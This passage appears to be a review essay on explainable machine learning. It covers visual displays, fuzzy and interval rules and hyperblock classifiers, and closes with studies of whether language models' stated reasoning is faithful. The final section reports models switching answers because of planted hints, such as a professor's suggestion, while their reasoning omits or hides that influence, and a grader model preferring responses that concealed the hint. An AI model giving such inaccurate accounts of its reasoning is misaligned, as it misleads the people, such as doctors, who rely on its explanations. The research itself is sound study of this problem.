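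When Dovhalets and colleagues shrank the Wisconsin images to 25 by 25 pixels, the network's accuracy was 98.54%. A drawing that small can hardly preserve nine scores exactly, since a one-step change in a score would move the line by less than a pixel. So the network did not need lossless images to reach that accuracy. It is still a black box by the survey's own classification, whatever the form of its input.

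The images did lead to a simpler rule. Dovhalets and colleagues noticed in sample images that the two classes differed in the height of the figure's top point. They plotted the heights and found that a single threshold separated the classes almost completely. The survey advocates this kind of discovery by eye. But the height is another weighted sum, with the sines of the angles as weights, and a doctor would find it no easier to interpret than the endpoint.

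Kovalerchuk and colleagues also report that GLC-L reduced handwritten digits from 484 dimensions to 249 while accuracy fell only from 95.17% to 94.83%. The original experiment was easier than this suggests, because Kovalerchuk and Dovhalets used only the digits 0 and 1, with 900 images of each, and measured accuracy on the same images they used to fit the model. They reduced the dimensions by removing pixels whose segments were nearly upright. They report the drop in accuracy as 0.28 points in one sentence, but in another they give the reduced accuracy as 93.84%, implying a drop of 1.3 points. Accuracy was 83.77% with 91 pixels left, and about 93% on held-out images with all 484 pixels. They compare their accuracy favourably with the 88% to 92.4% of older linear classifiers, but those classifiers had to distinguish all ten digits.

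Another of their experiments compared GLC-L with parallel coordinates. The data were again images of the digits 0 and 1, which a neural network had compressed to 24 numbers each. The classes separated clearly in GLC-L and overlapped in parallel coordinates. But the software had chosen the GLC-L angles to separate the classes, while nobody had tuned the parallel axes. The GLC-L plot was also lossless only with respect to the 24 numbers, which mean nothing to a person reading digits.

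### People looking for patterns

Kovalerchuk and colleagues describe several experiments that used stars to test whether people can find patterns in these displays. In an ordinary star display, the axes radiate from a centre, and a line joins the case's values into a closed outline. The paired version puts two features on each sector, so it needs half as many corners. With 48 and 96 features, and later with up to 192, people were better at finding patterns in paired stars than in ordinary stars or parallel coordinates. Kovalerchuk and colleagues attribute this to the smaller number of corners.

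That explanation is plausible, and the comparison is fair in that all three displays are lossless. But the survey doesn't report the number of participants, error rates or times, so we can't tell from it how large the advantage was. Its example with real data shows nine molecules, some of them musks. Nine stars side by side don't overlap, and comparing them is much easier than finding a rule for hundreds of patients. The experiments support using paired stars to compare a few complicated cases.

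### Circles, depth and fewer lines

More recent work mostly tries to reduce the clutter. Williams and Kovalerchuk draw each feature as a circle around a common centre. They plot each value by its clockwise distance from the top of its circle, and join a case's values with a line running outwards. The idea comes from a 2010 study of computer-network traffic, whose plots used curved connections and had over 15% fewer crossings than parallel coordinates.

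Rotating the circles can turn any chosen case into a straight vertical line, so that every other case appears as a deviation from it. Williams and Kovalerchuk suggest using this with k-nearest neighbours, a classifier that gives a new case the most common class among the k most similar training cases. A doctor would see her patient as a straight line with the deciding neighbours around it, and could judge whether they really are similar. They demonstrate the display on a second Wisconsin dataset, with 30 features, by drawing the average benign case and its 15 nearest neighbours. With k-nearest neighbours, the picture shows the cases on which the classifier based its answer, but not how it weighed the features when it measured similarity.

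Williams and Kovalerchuk also have a procedure for removing clutter. The software finds the positions on the circles through which only one class passes, enlarges the busiest ones and deletes the lines that connect them. The picture becomes much clearer, but the deleted lines showed which values belonged to the same case, so the drawing is no longer lossless. They don't mention this, though they do acknowledge that a screen can fit, and people can analyse, only a limited number of circles. Most of their demonstrations use Fisher's iris data, 150 flowers with four measurements each, and they did not test the display on users.

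Martinez and Kovalerchuk (2024), in *General Line Coordinates in 3D*, add a third dimension instead. Lines that coincide on a flat display can then pass at different heights, and the height can represent a linear model's output. Martinez and Kovalerchuk concede that finding a good viewing angle is a challenge for the user. Their examples again use the iris flower data.

Williams and Kovalerchuk (2025), in *Boosting of Classification Models with Human-in-the-Loop Computational Visual Knowledge Discovery*, draw only the cases whose model outputs fall within the range that contains all of the model's mistakes. If every misclassified patient has an output between 4 and 6, for example, then the patients below 4 all belong to one class and those above 6 to the other, so simple rules can classify them. This directs attention to the hard cases, and it works with any of the displays. It helps less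 when one badly misclassified patient stretches the range across most of the data.

### From a picture to a reason

Kovalerchuk and colleagues call GLC displays interpretable because they use the original features rather than artificial ones. This is an advantage over PCA and t-SNE for a single case, but the advantage shrinks with many cases. The 683 Wisconsin patients, drawn in five pairs, produce 2,732 line segments, and many of these lie exactly on top of each other because the scores are whole numbers. A viewer who cannot make out a patient's line cannot read her scores, so the information is lost to the viewer, as it would be if PCA had dropped it. Gharawi writes that each case is lossless by itself but that together the figures hide one another, and that people could not build the rules from the picture without a separate analysis. Drawing common paths with wider lines helps a little.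 The survey acknowledges that methods that draw one point per case have much less of this overlap.

Even a perfectly clear lossless display is only another form of the data table. A doctor can read all nine scores from a figure in shifted paired coordinates, but she already had them. The figure is the same whichever model classified the patient, so it cannot be the reason for the model's answer. In Gharawi's case, the reason is the three rectangles, which can be described in a sentence without the picture. Gharawi's clearest drawing shows only the four features in the rule and leaves out the other five.

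GLC-L comes closer because its angles are part of the model. But it draws a weighted sum, and the survey classes a weighted sum of unlike features as a quasi-explanation. Laying the terms end to end does not change that. Kovalerchuk and colleagues implicitly accept this when they add that the staircase method can convert the GLC-L model into rules.

Dovhalets and colleagues defend visual explanations differently. They argue that people can keep only about seven items of text in mind but recognise a face at a glance, so a visual explanation can carry much more than a verbal one. They admit that the patterns in the Wisconsin figures are easier to see than to describe. Seeing the patterns may be enough to sort new cases quickly, but it isn't enough to check a model against medical knowledge, because medical textbooks don't describe polylines that lean to the right, and a doctor who disagreed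 with the model could not say which part of the figure was wrong.

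## Explaining with intervals and fuzzy terms

Kovalerchuk and colleagues' other remedy is to describe a model more coarsely. A complete and correct account of a model's reasoning can be too long to follow, as with a decision-tree branch with fifty conditions. They suggest replacing exact values with information granules, which are groups of values that people treat as one unit, such as the interval from 120 to 139 or the values called "high". *The Principle of Justifiable Granularity and an Optimization of Information Granularity Allocation* (Pedrycz, 2011) lists intervals, fuzzy sets, rough sets and probability distributions among the forms a granule can take.

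The survey's example is a branch with the conditions x₁ > 5, x₂ < 6 and x₃ > 10, where x₁ is an object's width, x₂ its weight and x₃ its length. In words, a large, light object belongs to class 1. A bucket might be a typical case, so one could also tell the user that things like buckets belong to class 1.

Each step makes the rule easier to grasp and changes it a little. "Large" merges width and length, which hides that the object must pass both tests. A plank 4 units wide and 40 long is large by most people's standards, but it fails the rule. The bucket adds properties that aren't in the rule, and a reader might conclude that the model recognises containers.

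Kovalerchuk and colleagues consider how to extract such coarse rules from a black box an open question, and would start with models that are already readable. They note that the task is the reverse of fuzzy control, in which an engineer first writes rules in words ("if A is large and B is small, run D slowly") and then fits the numbers.

### "High" as a function

A fuzzy term has a membership function, which gives every value a degree from 0 to 1. For systolic blood pressure, one could define "high" as

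μ(x) = (x − 120) / 20 for readings from 120 to 140,

with 0 below that range and 1 above it. A reading of 130 is then high to degree 0.5. With a sharp limit at 130, readings of 129 and 131 would fall on opposite sides, although a second measurement could easily reverse them. Here they get 0.45 and 0.55. The degree is not a probability. The doctor knows that the reading is 130, and the 0.5 describes how well the word fits it.

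A rule with two conditions needs a way to combine their degrees, usually by taking the smaller one or by multiplying them. The choice can change which case fits the rule better. Suppose the conditions are high blood pressure and high cholesterol, and one patient meets them to degrees 0.5 and 0.5, and another to degrees 0.4 and 0.9. The first patient fits the rule better by the minimum (0.5 against 0.4), but the second fits better by the product (0.36 against 0.25).

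In fuzzy control, engineers then tune the membership functions on data. Kovalerchuk and colleagues report that the tuned controllers can compete with models built from physics. But tuning can make a rule misleading as an explanation. If it moved the start of "high" from 120 to 100, the rule's wording would stay the same and a doctor would misread it. Fumanal-Idocin (2025), in *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner*, warns that fuzzy rules are interpretable only if the words divide the scale sensibly and the rules are few, and that many existing methods guarantee neither.

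### A radiologist's words and a computer's numbers

The survey's model for comparing an expert's rules with rules from data is a radiology project on calcifications, small deposits of calcium that show up on mammograms. In *Consistent and complete data and "expert" mining in medicine*, Kovalerchuk, Vityaev and Ruiz (2001) wanted a set of rules that was consistent, meaning that the rules did not contradict each other, the expert's own rules or the confirmed cases. They also wanted the set to be complete, meaning that it covered as many combinations of features as possible. *Prototype internet consultation system for radiologists* (Kovalerchuk, Ruiz and colleagues, 1998) and *Probabilistic Dynamic Logic of Phenomena and Cognition* (Vityaev, Kovalerchuk and colleagues, 2011), also from the project, give the details.

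The radiologist James Ruiz described cases by eleven yes-or-no features, such as whether the number of calcifications was large. Eleven such features make 2,048 combinations, too many to ask him about one at a time. The researchers used two shortcuts:

- **Grouping.** Three of the features went into a single judgement about amount and volume, and five into one about shape and density. With the other three features, that left five at the top level.
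- **Monotonicity.** Ruiz agreed that an additional suspicious finding never makes a case less suspicious. If he called a case suspicious, the software could therefore fill in the same answer for every case with those findings and more.

Thirteen questions then settled the top level, twelve settled shape and density, and at most eight settled amount and volume. That makes at most 33, though the 1998 paper puts the total at about 40.

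The answers produced a formula short enough to read aloud. The amount is suspicious if the volume is large, or if the total number and the number per cubic centimetre are both large. Shape and density are suspicious if the calcifications are markedly irregular or vary markedly in shape, or if their density and their variation in size and in density are all marked. Taking the remaining features in the order of the 1998 paper, a case is suspicious if any of these holds:

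- the amount and the shape are both suspicious;
- the calcifications follow a milk duct;
- there are associated findings, together with a suspicious amount, a suspicious shape or a worrying comparison with an earlier examination.

Separately, software derived rules from 156 cases with a known diagnosis, and Ruiz commented on some of them.

| Rule from the data | Accuracy on test cases | Ruiz's comment |
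|---|---|---|
| Total above 30, volume above 5 cm³, density moderate: malignant | 100% | Might have promise, but "I would consider it risky" |
| Variation in shape marked, number from 10 to 20, irregularity moderate: malignant | 100% | "I would trust this rule" |
| Variation in size moderate, variation in shape mild, irregularity mild: benign | 92.86% | "I would trust this rule" |

Ruiz's trust did not follow the accuracy figures. For the first rule, his formula suggests a reason. Total and volume both concern the amount, and moderate density does not make the shape suspicious, so by his formula the case might not be suspicious. But the formula doesn't support the second rule either. It requires a suspicious amount as well as marked variation in shape, and a number from 10 to 20 is not enough without a large total. Either Ruiz was using knowledge that the questions had not brought out, or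 he learned something from "from 10 to 20" that he did not learn from "large". The papers don't give his reasons, and without them one can't decide whether the second rule counts as explained.

The rules from the data were fairly accurate, partly because they could decline to answer. In the 1998 paper, 44 rules diagnosed 139 of the 156 cases and were right on 82% of them (Vityaev and colleagues report 86% of 134). The 18 strictest rules were right on 96.6% of the cases they covered but left 68 undiagnosed. Both papers describe the strict rules' three errors as false alarms, but the table in the 1998 paper lists them as missed cancers, a much worse mistake. A neural network was perfect on the training data but only 66% accurate when tested. The 44 rules were right on 73% of all cases, so they beat the network even if every undiagnosed case counts as an error. This comparison is weak evidence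 of how a modern network would perform, because it used few cases and a network from the 1990s.

### How wide should a granule be?

Ruiz never had to say where "large" begins, and the software put the limit for the total at 30. Pedrycz's principle of justifiable granularity is a general method for setting such limits from data. A granule should cover many of the data points, but it should also be narrow, because "between 50 and 250" is true of nearly everybody's blood pressure and tells a doctor nothing. The principle is to choose the bounds that make

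coverage × specificity

as large as possible. For an interval from a to b, Dai, Pedrycz and colleagues (2026), in *Informed Machine Learning with Knowledge Landmarks*, define coverage as the share of the data inside it and specificity as 1 − (b − a)/range, where the range is a scale chosen to suit the data.

One can build an interval from the nine readings 118, 121, 124, 126, 130, 133, 139, 150 and 178 by starting from the median, 130, and choosing each bound separately. For an upper bound b, coverage is the number of readings above the median and up to b, and specificity is 1 − (b − 130)/48, which falls to zero at the highest reading.

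| Upper bound | Readings covered | Specificity | Score | Score with specificity squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 139 | 2 | 0.81 | 1.63 | **1.32** |
| 150 | 3 | 0.58 | **1.75** | 1.02 |
| 178 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best bound is 150. If one squares the specificity to give narrowness more weight, the best bound for the same patients is 139.

Kosheleva and Kreinovich, in *Measures of Specificity Used in the Principle of Justifiable Granularity*, explain where the product comes from. Suppose a granule covers a proportion P of the data. Each covered point has a usefulness u, which falls as the granule gets wider, and each point left out has a fixed usefulness u₀. The average is

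P·u + (1 − P)·u₀ = P·(u − u₀) + u₀,

so the best granule is the one with the largest P·(u − u₀). Specificity is therefore the advantage of summarising a point over discarding it. They also ask which measures of specificity keep the same ranking of granules under natural changes, such as an unnoticed measurement error that widens every granule equally. Their answer includes exponential functions and powers of (1 − c × width), which had also worked best in practice. But it leaves the power open. In the example, any power above about 1.2 moves the bound from 150 to 139, and any power above about 4.8 moves it to 133.

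The scale also affects the best bound. If the highest reading had been 160 instead of 178, the 48 in the formula would become 30, and the best bound would be 139 without any squaring. That one patient's reading changes the bound even though the granule excludes the patient in both cases. Wang, Liu and Yu (2023), in *Synergistic Mechanism of Designing Information Granules*, show a similar dependence in a more elaborate version of the method. When they raised two parameters from 0 to 1 on artificial data, one interval widened from 3.5 to 5.7 units.

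The principle usefully makes the choice of detail explicit, but someone still has to make that choice. It also uses only the readings, so an interval from 130 to 150 describes where blood pressures above the median tend to lie in this group. Doctors, however, call a pressure "high" because of what happens to people who have it, and finding where "high" begins requires knowing which patients later fell ill.

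Dai and colleagues use granules in the opposite direction, to put coarse knowledge into a model. Each piece of knowledge pairs a fuzzy region of inputs with a fuzzy range of outputs, and training penalises predictions that fit the pairs badly. A vague pair has low specificity, so it influences the model less. On two physics problems where the training data covered only a small region, these models predicted better over the whole range than models trained on the data alone. However, the coarse knowledge came from simulations, and real experts may supply ranges that are wrong as well as vague.

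### Hyperblocks

A hyperblock is a set of intervals, one for each feature, together with a class. With two features it is a rectangle, and with three a box. A case belongs to the hyperblock, and gets its class, if all the case's values lie within the intervals. Snyder, Gallagher and Kovalerchuk (2025) build whole classifiers from hyperblocks in *Fully Explainable Classification Models Using Hyperblocks*. No step adds unlike features together, so the survey's objection to weighted sums doesn't apply.

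The software starts with small blocks that contain training cases of only one class and tries to merge them. On every feature, a merged block runs from the lower of the two minimums to the higher of the two maximums. Suppose one benign block has clump thickness from 1 to 3 and chromatin from 1 to 2, and another has thickness from 2 to 5 and chromatin from 2 to 3. The merged block has thickness from 1 to 5 and chromatin from 1 to 3. It includes thickness 5 with chromatin 1, a combination that was in neither original block. If a malignant training case has those scores, the software doesn't merge the blocks. If no training case of either class has them, the software merges the blocks, and the model will classify future patients with those scores as benign.

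Three further procedures simplify the result:

- **Removing features.** The software widens one interval to the feature's full range. If no training case of another class gets in, the condition was unnecessary and the software drops it.
- **Removing blocks.** It assigns each training case to the largest block that contains it, and deletes the blocks left with too few cases.
- **Joining blocks.** If two blocks differ on only one feature, a single block can allow either of two intervals on that feature. With nine features, this takes ten conditions instead of eighteen.

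The order in which the software tests the features affects the explanation. Cell size and cell shape tend to rise together, so a limit on either might be enough to keep the malignant cases out of a benign block. The software would drop whichever limit it tested first, and a doctor who saw only a limit on shape would not learn that a limit on size would have worked too. Snyder and colleagues order the features by their coefficients in a linear model, but add that an expert might choose a better order. Using these coefficients is a little awkward given the survey's view of them, though the linear model plays no part in the classification.

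When a new case falls outside every block, Snyder and colleagues compare it with each training case by counting the features on which the two differ by less than a set threshold. The most similar cases then vote. An expert could set each feature's threshold to the smallest difference that matters. Without an expert, the researchers used a quarter of the feature's standard deviation.

On the Wisconsin data, the blocks and the vote together were 96.6% accurate in ten-fold cross-validation, with an average of 9.8 blocks and 28.4 conditions (clauses). In the same comparison, a random forest scored 96.91%, or about two more patients correct out of 683, and a single decision tree scored 93.53%. An earlier version with 37.7 blocks and 339 clauses had reached 97.74%. Snyder and colleagues say that simplification adds at most two or three mistakes, but a drop of 1.12 points across 683 patients is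 about eight. The simplification may still be worthwhile, since it leaves a twelfth of the clauses.

The largest benign block contains 93.2% of the benign cases and has only four conditions. If the features are in the repository's order, these concern cell shape, bare nuclei, chromatin and mitoses. The block sets no limit on clump thickness, so a patient with the maximum score of 10 could fall inside it and be classified as benign. No malignant training case did, but a doctor might well object to the missing limit. She can notice it because the whole block fits in a sentence. This is an advantage over the random forest, which may have similar gaps that nobody can see.

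### Tracing a decision in a model too large to read

Snyder and colleagues also trained hyperblocks on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The final model has 2,534 blocks and 1.43 million clauses, about 564 per block. The blocks covered 70% of the test images, and a vote among similar training images classified the rest. Overall accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 99.77% for a convolutional network they cite.

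They argue that the hyperblocks are still preferable where trust matters, because a user can trace every decision, while someone could study a network's weights for days without understanding its logic. They also compare the model's 2.86 million numbers, two per clause, with the 25.6 million and 138.4 million parameters of two well-known networks, but those networks were designed for photographs. LeNet-5, a 1998 network for handwritten digits, has about 60,000 parameters and an error rate of about 1%, so the hyperblock model is both larger and less accurate than a network designed for the same task.

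To trace one decision, a reader has to find a block that contains the image and read its conditions. An average block has eleven times as many conditions as the fifty-condition branch that was already too long to follow. Each condition limits the brightness of a single pixel, which has no name and no meaning to a person reading digits. Three images in ten have no block, so the reader gets only a list of similar images and a count of matching pixels.

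Approving the model in advance is harder still. A reviewer who spent one second on each clause would need fifty eight-hour days and would probably remember very little afterwards. Checking a random sample is more realistic. A reviewer who examined 300 randomly chosen blocks and found none absurd could reasonably conclude that at most about 1% of all the blocks are absurd. That would be useful evidence about the model's quality, but the reviewer still wouldn't understand how the model recognises a 3.

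The digit model is therefore traceable but not explained, at least by the survey's definitions. In the terms of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, a reader can follow any part of it but cannot simulate the whole. Traceability still lets an engineer find and correct the block responsible for a mistake, and the traced reason is certain to be true because the block is part of the model itself. A doctor deciding whether to use a model at all needs something closer to the ten Wisconsin blocks.

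Digits 2 and 7 alone needed 44 blocks and 749 clauses, with an accuracy of 98.87%, so the size depends heavily on the problem. *Compact Rule-Based Classifier Learning via Gradient Descent* (2025) instead describes a fuzzy system in which the user limits the size by setting the maximum number of rules and conditions before training. The user then knows in advance that the result will be readable, but not how accurate it will be.

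### Granular balls

Other researchers group cases into balls instead of boxes. According to *SCGNN* (2026), a granular ball summarises the cases it contains by a centre, a radius and the mix of classes among them. *Fuzzy Granule Density-Based Outlier Detection with Multi-Scale Granular Balls* (2025) gives the rule for choosing a set of balls, which is to minimise

λ₁ × (all cases / cases covered) + λ₂ × (number of balls).

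More balls describe the data more accurately but make the model more complex, and the two weights set how much complexity is acceptable. As with the blood-pressure bound, the level of detail depends on numbers the user picks.

A ball is harder for a doctor to interpret than a box because "within 2.5 of this patient" combines differences in clump thickness, chromatin and seven other features into one distance. Distance is also one of the survey's examples of a foreign term.

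Balls make more sense when the data are networks, because there a ball can be a group of connected parts. A graph neural network takes such data as input, for example a molecule, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Most methods for explaining these networks delete one edge at a time and record the change in the output. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, object that some edges matter only together. A nitro group is one nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygen atoms, and splitting it up destroys what a chemist would recognise. Their method, SeeExplainer, therefore scores groups:

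1. It chooses the nodes with the most connections as centres, as many as the square root of the number of nodes, and attaches every other node to a centre.
2. It splits a group in two if the halves' ratios of edges to nodes add up to more than the ratio of the whole group, and repeats this until no group qualifies.
3. It removes each group, and each edge between groups, and records how far the network's output falls.
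4. It keeps the pieces whose removal matters more than the removal of an average single edge.

A nitro group has 2 edges and 3 nodes, a ratio of 0.67. Splitting it into a pair and a single atom gives 0.5 + 0, so it stays whole. A group that consists of a six-atom ring has a ratio of 1, but two halves of three atoms have 0.67 each, or 1.33 together, so it is split. Yet chemists treat a benzene ring as a unit just as they do a nitro group. The grouping depends only on how the atoms are connected, not on which atoms they are, so the pieces may not be domain terms.

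Chen and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets and two kinds of network. They measured the network's output on the explanation alone minus its output on the rest of the input. SeeExplainer had the best average in all twenty comparisons, often by a wide margin. Part of the lead may come from size, which the tables don't report. The competing explanations were restricted to preset sizes while SeeExplainer's were not, and a larger piece of a molecule will usually preserve more of the output. Chen and colleagues leave trials in medicine and other real settings to future work, so it is too early to say whether the groups help domain experts.

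### Adding words to learned rules

Fuzzy rules learned from data need not contain words. *Factual and Counterfactual Explanation of Fuzzy Information Granules* (Stepin, Catalá Bolós and colleagues, 2021) uses an algorithm called FURIA, which gives each rule its own fuzzy intervals. One rule might use a thickness of roughly 5 to 6 and another roughly 4.5 to 7, with no shared vocabulary. The paper adds a linguistic layer, a set of words with fixed meanings that apply to all the rules, so that the system can explain in words why it chose a class and why it did not choose the others. In tests on styles of beer and types of vehicle, the classifiers were about as accurate as a random forest.

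Translating intervals into words can introduce new errors. Suppose "medium" covers thicknesses from 4 to 7 and a rule applies only from 5 to 6. The explanation "because the thickness is medium" is true for a patient with a thickness of 5, but a thickness of 4 is also medium and the rule doesn't apply to it. The verbal terms are in effect a small surrogate for the rules, so they need the same check for agreement.

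*From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) deals with this by keeping the numbers. It explains a large network for images of the digestive tract by measuring how similar each patch of an image is to a set of typical patches. Each similarity gets the word that fits it best, and the decision uses the similarity multiplied by the degree to which the word fits. According to the paper, this ensures that the rules in words agree with the decisions. But two patches can both have "high" similarity and different numbers, so a reader cannot always work out the decision from the words alone. The network also measures similarity in its own internal terms, so "highly similar to patch 3" helps a doctor only if she can see what the two patches have in common.

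### When a threshold becomes a word

*Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers* (2025) shows that one can rewrite a fuzzy classifier as an ordinary one with sharp limits and exactly the same decisions. The rewritten version shows how much complexity the words were hiding. Two rules about the Wisconsin scores are enough to see this:

- If clump thickness is high and chromatin is high, then malignant.
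- If clump thickness is low and chromatin is low, then benign.

Let "high" rise steadily from 0 at a score of 1 to 1 at a score of 10, and let "low" be 1 minus "high". Write t and c for the degrees to which thickness and chromatin are high. If the software multiplies degrees and the stronger rule wins, the answer is "malignant" when

tc > (1 − t)(1 − c), which simplifies to t + c > 1.

In the original scores, this means that thickness plus chromatin must be above 11. Taking the minimum instead of the product gives the same boundary. Two rules that any doctor can read are therefore equivalent to a sum of unlike features, and the survey classes such a sum as a quasi-explanation. A version with sharp limits needs nine rules, from "thickness at least 2 and chromatin 10" to "thickness 10 and chromatin at least 2".

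This model predicts "malignant" for a patient with a thickness of 10 and a chromatin score of 2. The winning rule requires both scores to be high, and her chromatin is high only to degree 0.11, but the rule wins because the other rule has a degree of 0. A very high score on one finding makes up for a low score on the other, although the rule's wording suggests that both have to be abnormal. Reporting the degrees along with the words would at least show the doctor that the rule fits this patient badly.

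Replacing a number with a word also makes a rule harder to apply. A doctor who reads "if blood pressure is high" cannot tell whether a reading of 135 counts, and her colleague may use a different cutoff. The survey's test of understanding is whether people can classify new cases after studying a rule. By that test, the rule with a number should do better for readings near the cutoff.

The best argument for using words is the survey's early observation that a doctor is sure high blood pressure is relevant to heart disease, but much less sure which number counts as high. Medical knowledge can therefore confirm a rule about "high" pressure more firmly than a rule about pressure above 137, which may be an accident of the training data. An explanation such as "blood pressure is high (151, where the model's limit is 137)" includes both the word and the numbers. The doctor can compare the word with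 what she knows about the disease, and use the numbers to see that a somewhat different limit would not have changed the answer for this patient.

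## Explanations that language models write in words

A language model needs no separate step to turn numbers into words, because its output is already text. Given the nine scores of the Wisconsin patient, it might answer "malignant" and add that the clumps are thick and the chromatin abnormal. This explanation uses only terms from pathology, and a pathologist might agree with every statement. But the model may have answered "malignant" because the prompt also mentioned that the referring doctor suspected cancer. The 2020 survey's main concern was explanations that doctors cannot understand. A doctor can understand this explanation but cannot tell whether it gives the model's actual reason for the answer.

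### Reasons before and after the answer

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks one and adds it. If the user asks for reasons after the model has answered, the model produces text that is likely to follow such a question and answer. The network still has access to the activity that produced its answer. But as with a text generator trained on people's explanations, nothing ensures that the model's plausible reasons describe that activity.

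If a language model writes its reasons before its answer, as in "chain of thought", the reasons become part of the text from which the network computes the answer. They can then affect the answer, though they may leave out other influences on it.

In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the order of choice and rationale matters. Three language models answered a US survey about affordable housing in the role of respondents with a given party and housing tenure. Each model answered 90 matched prompts in three formats: a choice alone, a choice followed by a short rationale, and a rationale followed by a choice. Each prompt contained four questions, which gave 360 comparisons with the choice-only answers for each model and rationale format.

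| Model | Choices that differed, rationale after | Choices that differed, rationale before |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4% | 35.3% |

A rationale written after a choice cannot change that choice, so the middle column mainly measures noise, which arises because the models picked their tokens partly at random. Noise of that size would account for two-thirds of the change for Phi-4 and almost none of it for Gemma. Gemma's answers also shifted consistently towards less support for the housing.

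The rationale is therefore a poor guide to what the model does when nobody asks for one. A hospital that asked for rationales only during audits would be auditing a different procedure from the one it uses every day. The changed answers suggest that the rationale has some influence on the answer that follows it, and the experiment doesn't show that the rationale misdescribes how the model reached that answer.

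### Planting a cue

Nobody knows the true reason for most of a language model's answers, so researchers test its explanations by adding a known influence to the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added biasing features to prompts, such as a suggested answer, and found that these changed the models' answers without appearing in the stated reasoning.

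*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) describes a model that is asked which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The model correctly answers "Mississippian". When the researchers add that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is "Hohokam", the model switches to that answer. One response states that Mississippian seems to fit best but defers to the professor. Another asserts that the Hohokam are associated with the temple-mound builders, which sounds plausible but is wrong and doesn't include the reason the answer changed.

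The test counts only cases in which the model switches to the answer the cue suggests. A second language model then judges whether the reasoning acknowledges the cue's influence. Chua and Evans compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. For the professor cue, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for its ordinary counterpart. The rates for two other reasoning models were 47% and 68%. But when the cue was the user replying "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", the rate was close to zero for every model.

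Training may explain part of the gap. Developers often train ordinary models with a reward model that grades the whole response. When Chua and Evans used GPT-4o in place of such a grader, it preferred the responses that hid the cue. A single response doesn't show that the answer would have been different without the cue, so a grader that sees only that response may treat an honest admission as a mistake.

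*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the largest of these tests, ran twelve reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases, a text hint moved the answer to the suggested wrong option. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size hardly predicted it. Models acknowledged a hint framed as a leaked answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged a claim that they had chosen the suggested answer in an earlier conversation only 35.5% of the time.

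These percentages depend heavily on the method. An earlier test, which Young set out to extend, found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, probably in part because the hints were more explicit. Young's main judge checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint and gave an overall rate of 69.7%. A second procedure, which first accepted any reasoning that contained certain phrases, such as "the professor believes", gave 82.6% in the same cases. For the professor hint alone, the rates were 53.9% and 97.3%. Most of the reasoning evidently mentioned the professor, but the two methods differ on whether a mention counts as admitting the hint's influence.

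A user may also see only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both for keywords in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer did not. Young found the same pattern and describes it as suppression. "Suppression" may be too strong a word, because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, but a reader who sees only that answer still doesn't learn about the hint.

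*CRoS* (2026) uses a stricter version of the test. It includes only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and it makes them open-ended so that the model is unlikely to guess the suggested wrong answer.

### Incomplete or false?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since no short text can report everything that influenced a network. They took chains of thought that failed the cue test and replaced each with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer in more than 20% of cases, so the removed text had contributed to those answers. They also found that a hint can influence an answer through reasoning that never mentions the hint. In the archaeology example, the professor's opinion may have led to the false statement about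 the Hohokam, which may then have led to the answer.

Zaman and Srivastava then sampled many responses to each question. With 16 samples, the chance that at least one mentioned the professor rose to about 90% for one small model but stayed below 50% for two others. Extra samples made little difference for hints hidden in formatting or metadata. They conclude that many explanations that appear unfaithful are merely incomplete.

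This is less reassuring for a doctor, who usually reads only one response. If each response had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, there would still be about a 90% chance that at least one of 16 responses did. The omitted influence is also the one the doctor most needs to know about, because it changed the answer. "Incomplete" is a fair description of the text, but a reader who takes it for the whole reason still believes something false.

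### Do the reasons help to predict the model?

The cue test looks only for failures, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, wanted to measure what explanations get right. They gave 18 language models short descriptions of real cases, such as a patient with possible heart disease, and collected an answer and an explanation. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two features. If A₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, the score is

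(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered. A rise from 80% to 86%, for example, scores 30%. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 37%.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

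Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. They attribute the difference to self-knowledge. But an unrelated model with access only to the question and the answer could provide about nine-tenths of the explanations' benefit, so most of that benefit is not evidence that a model can report on its own workings.

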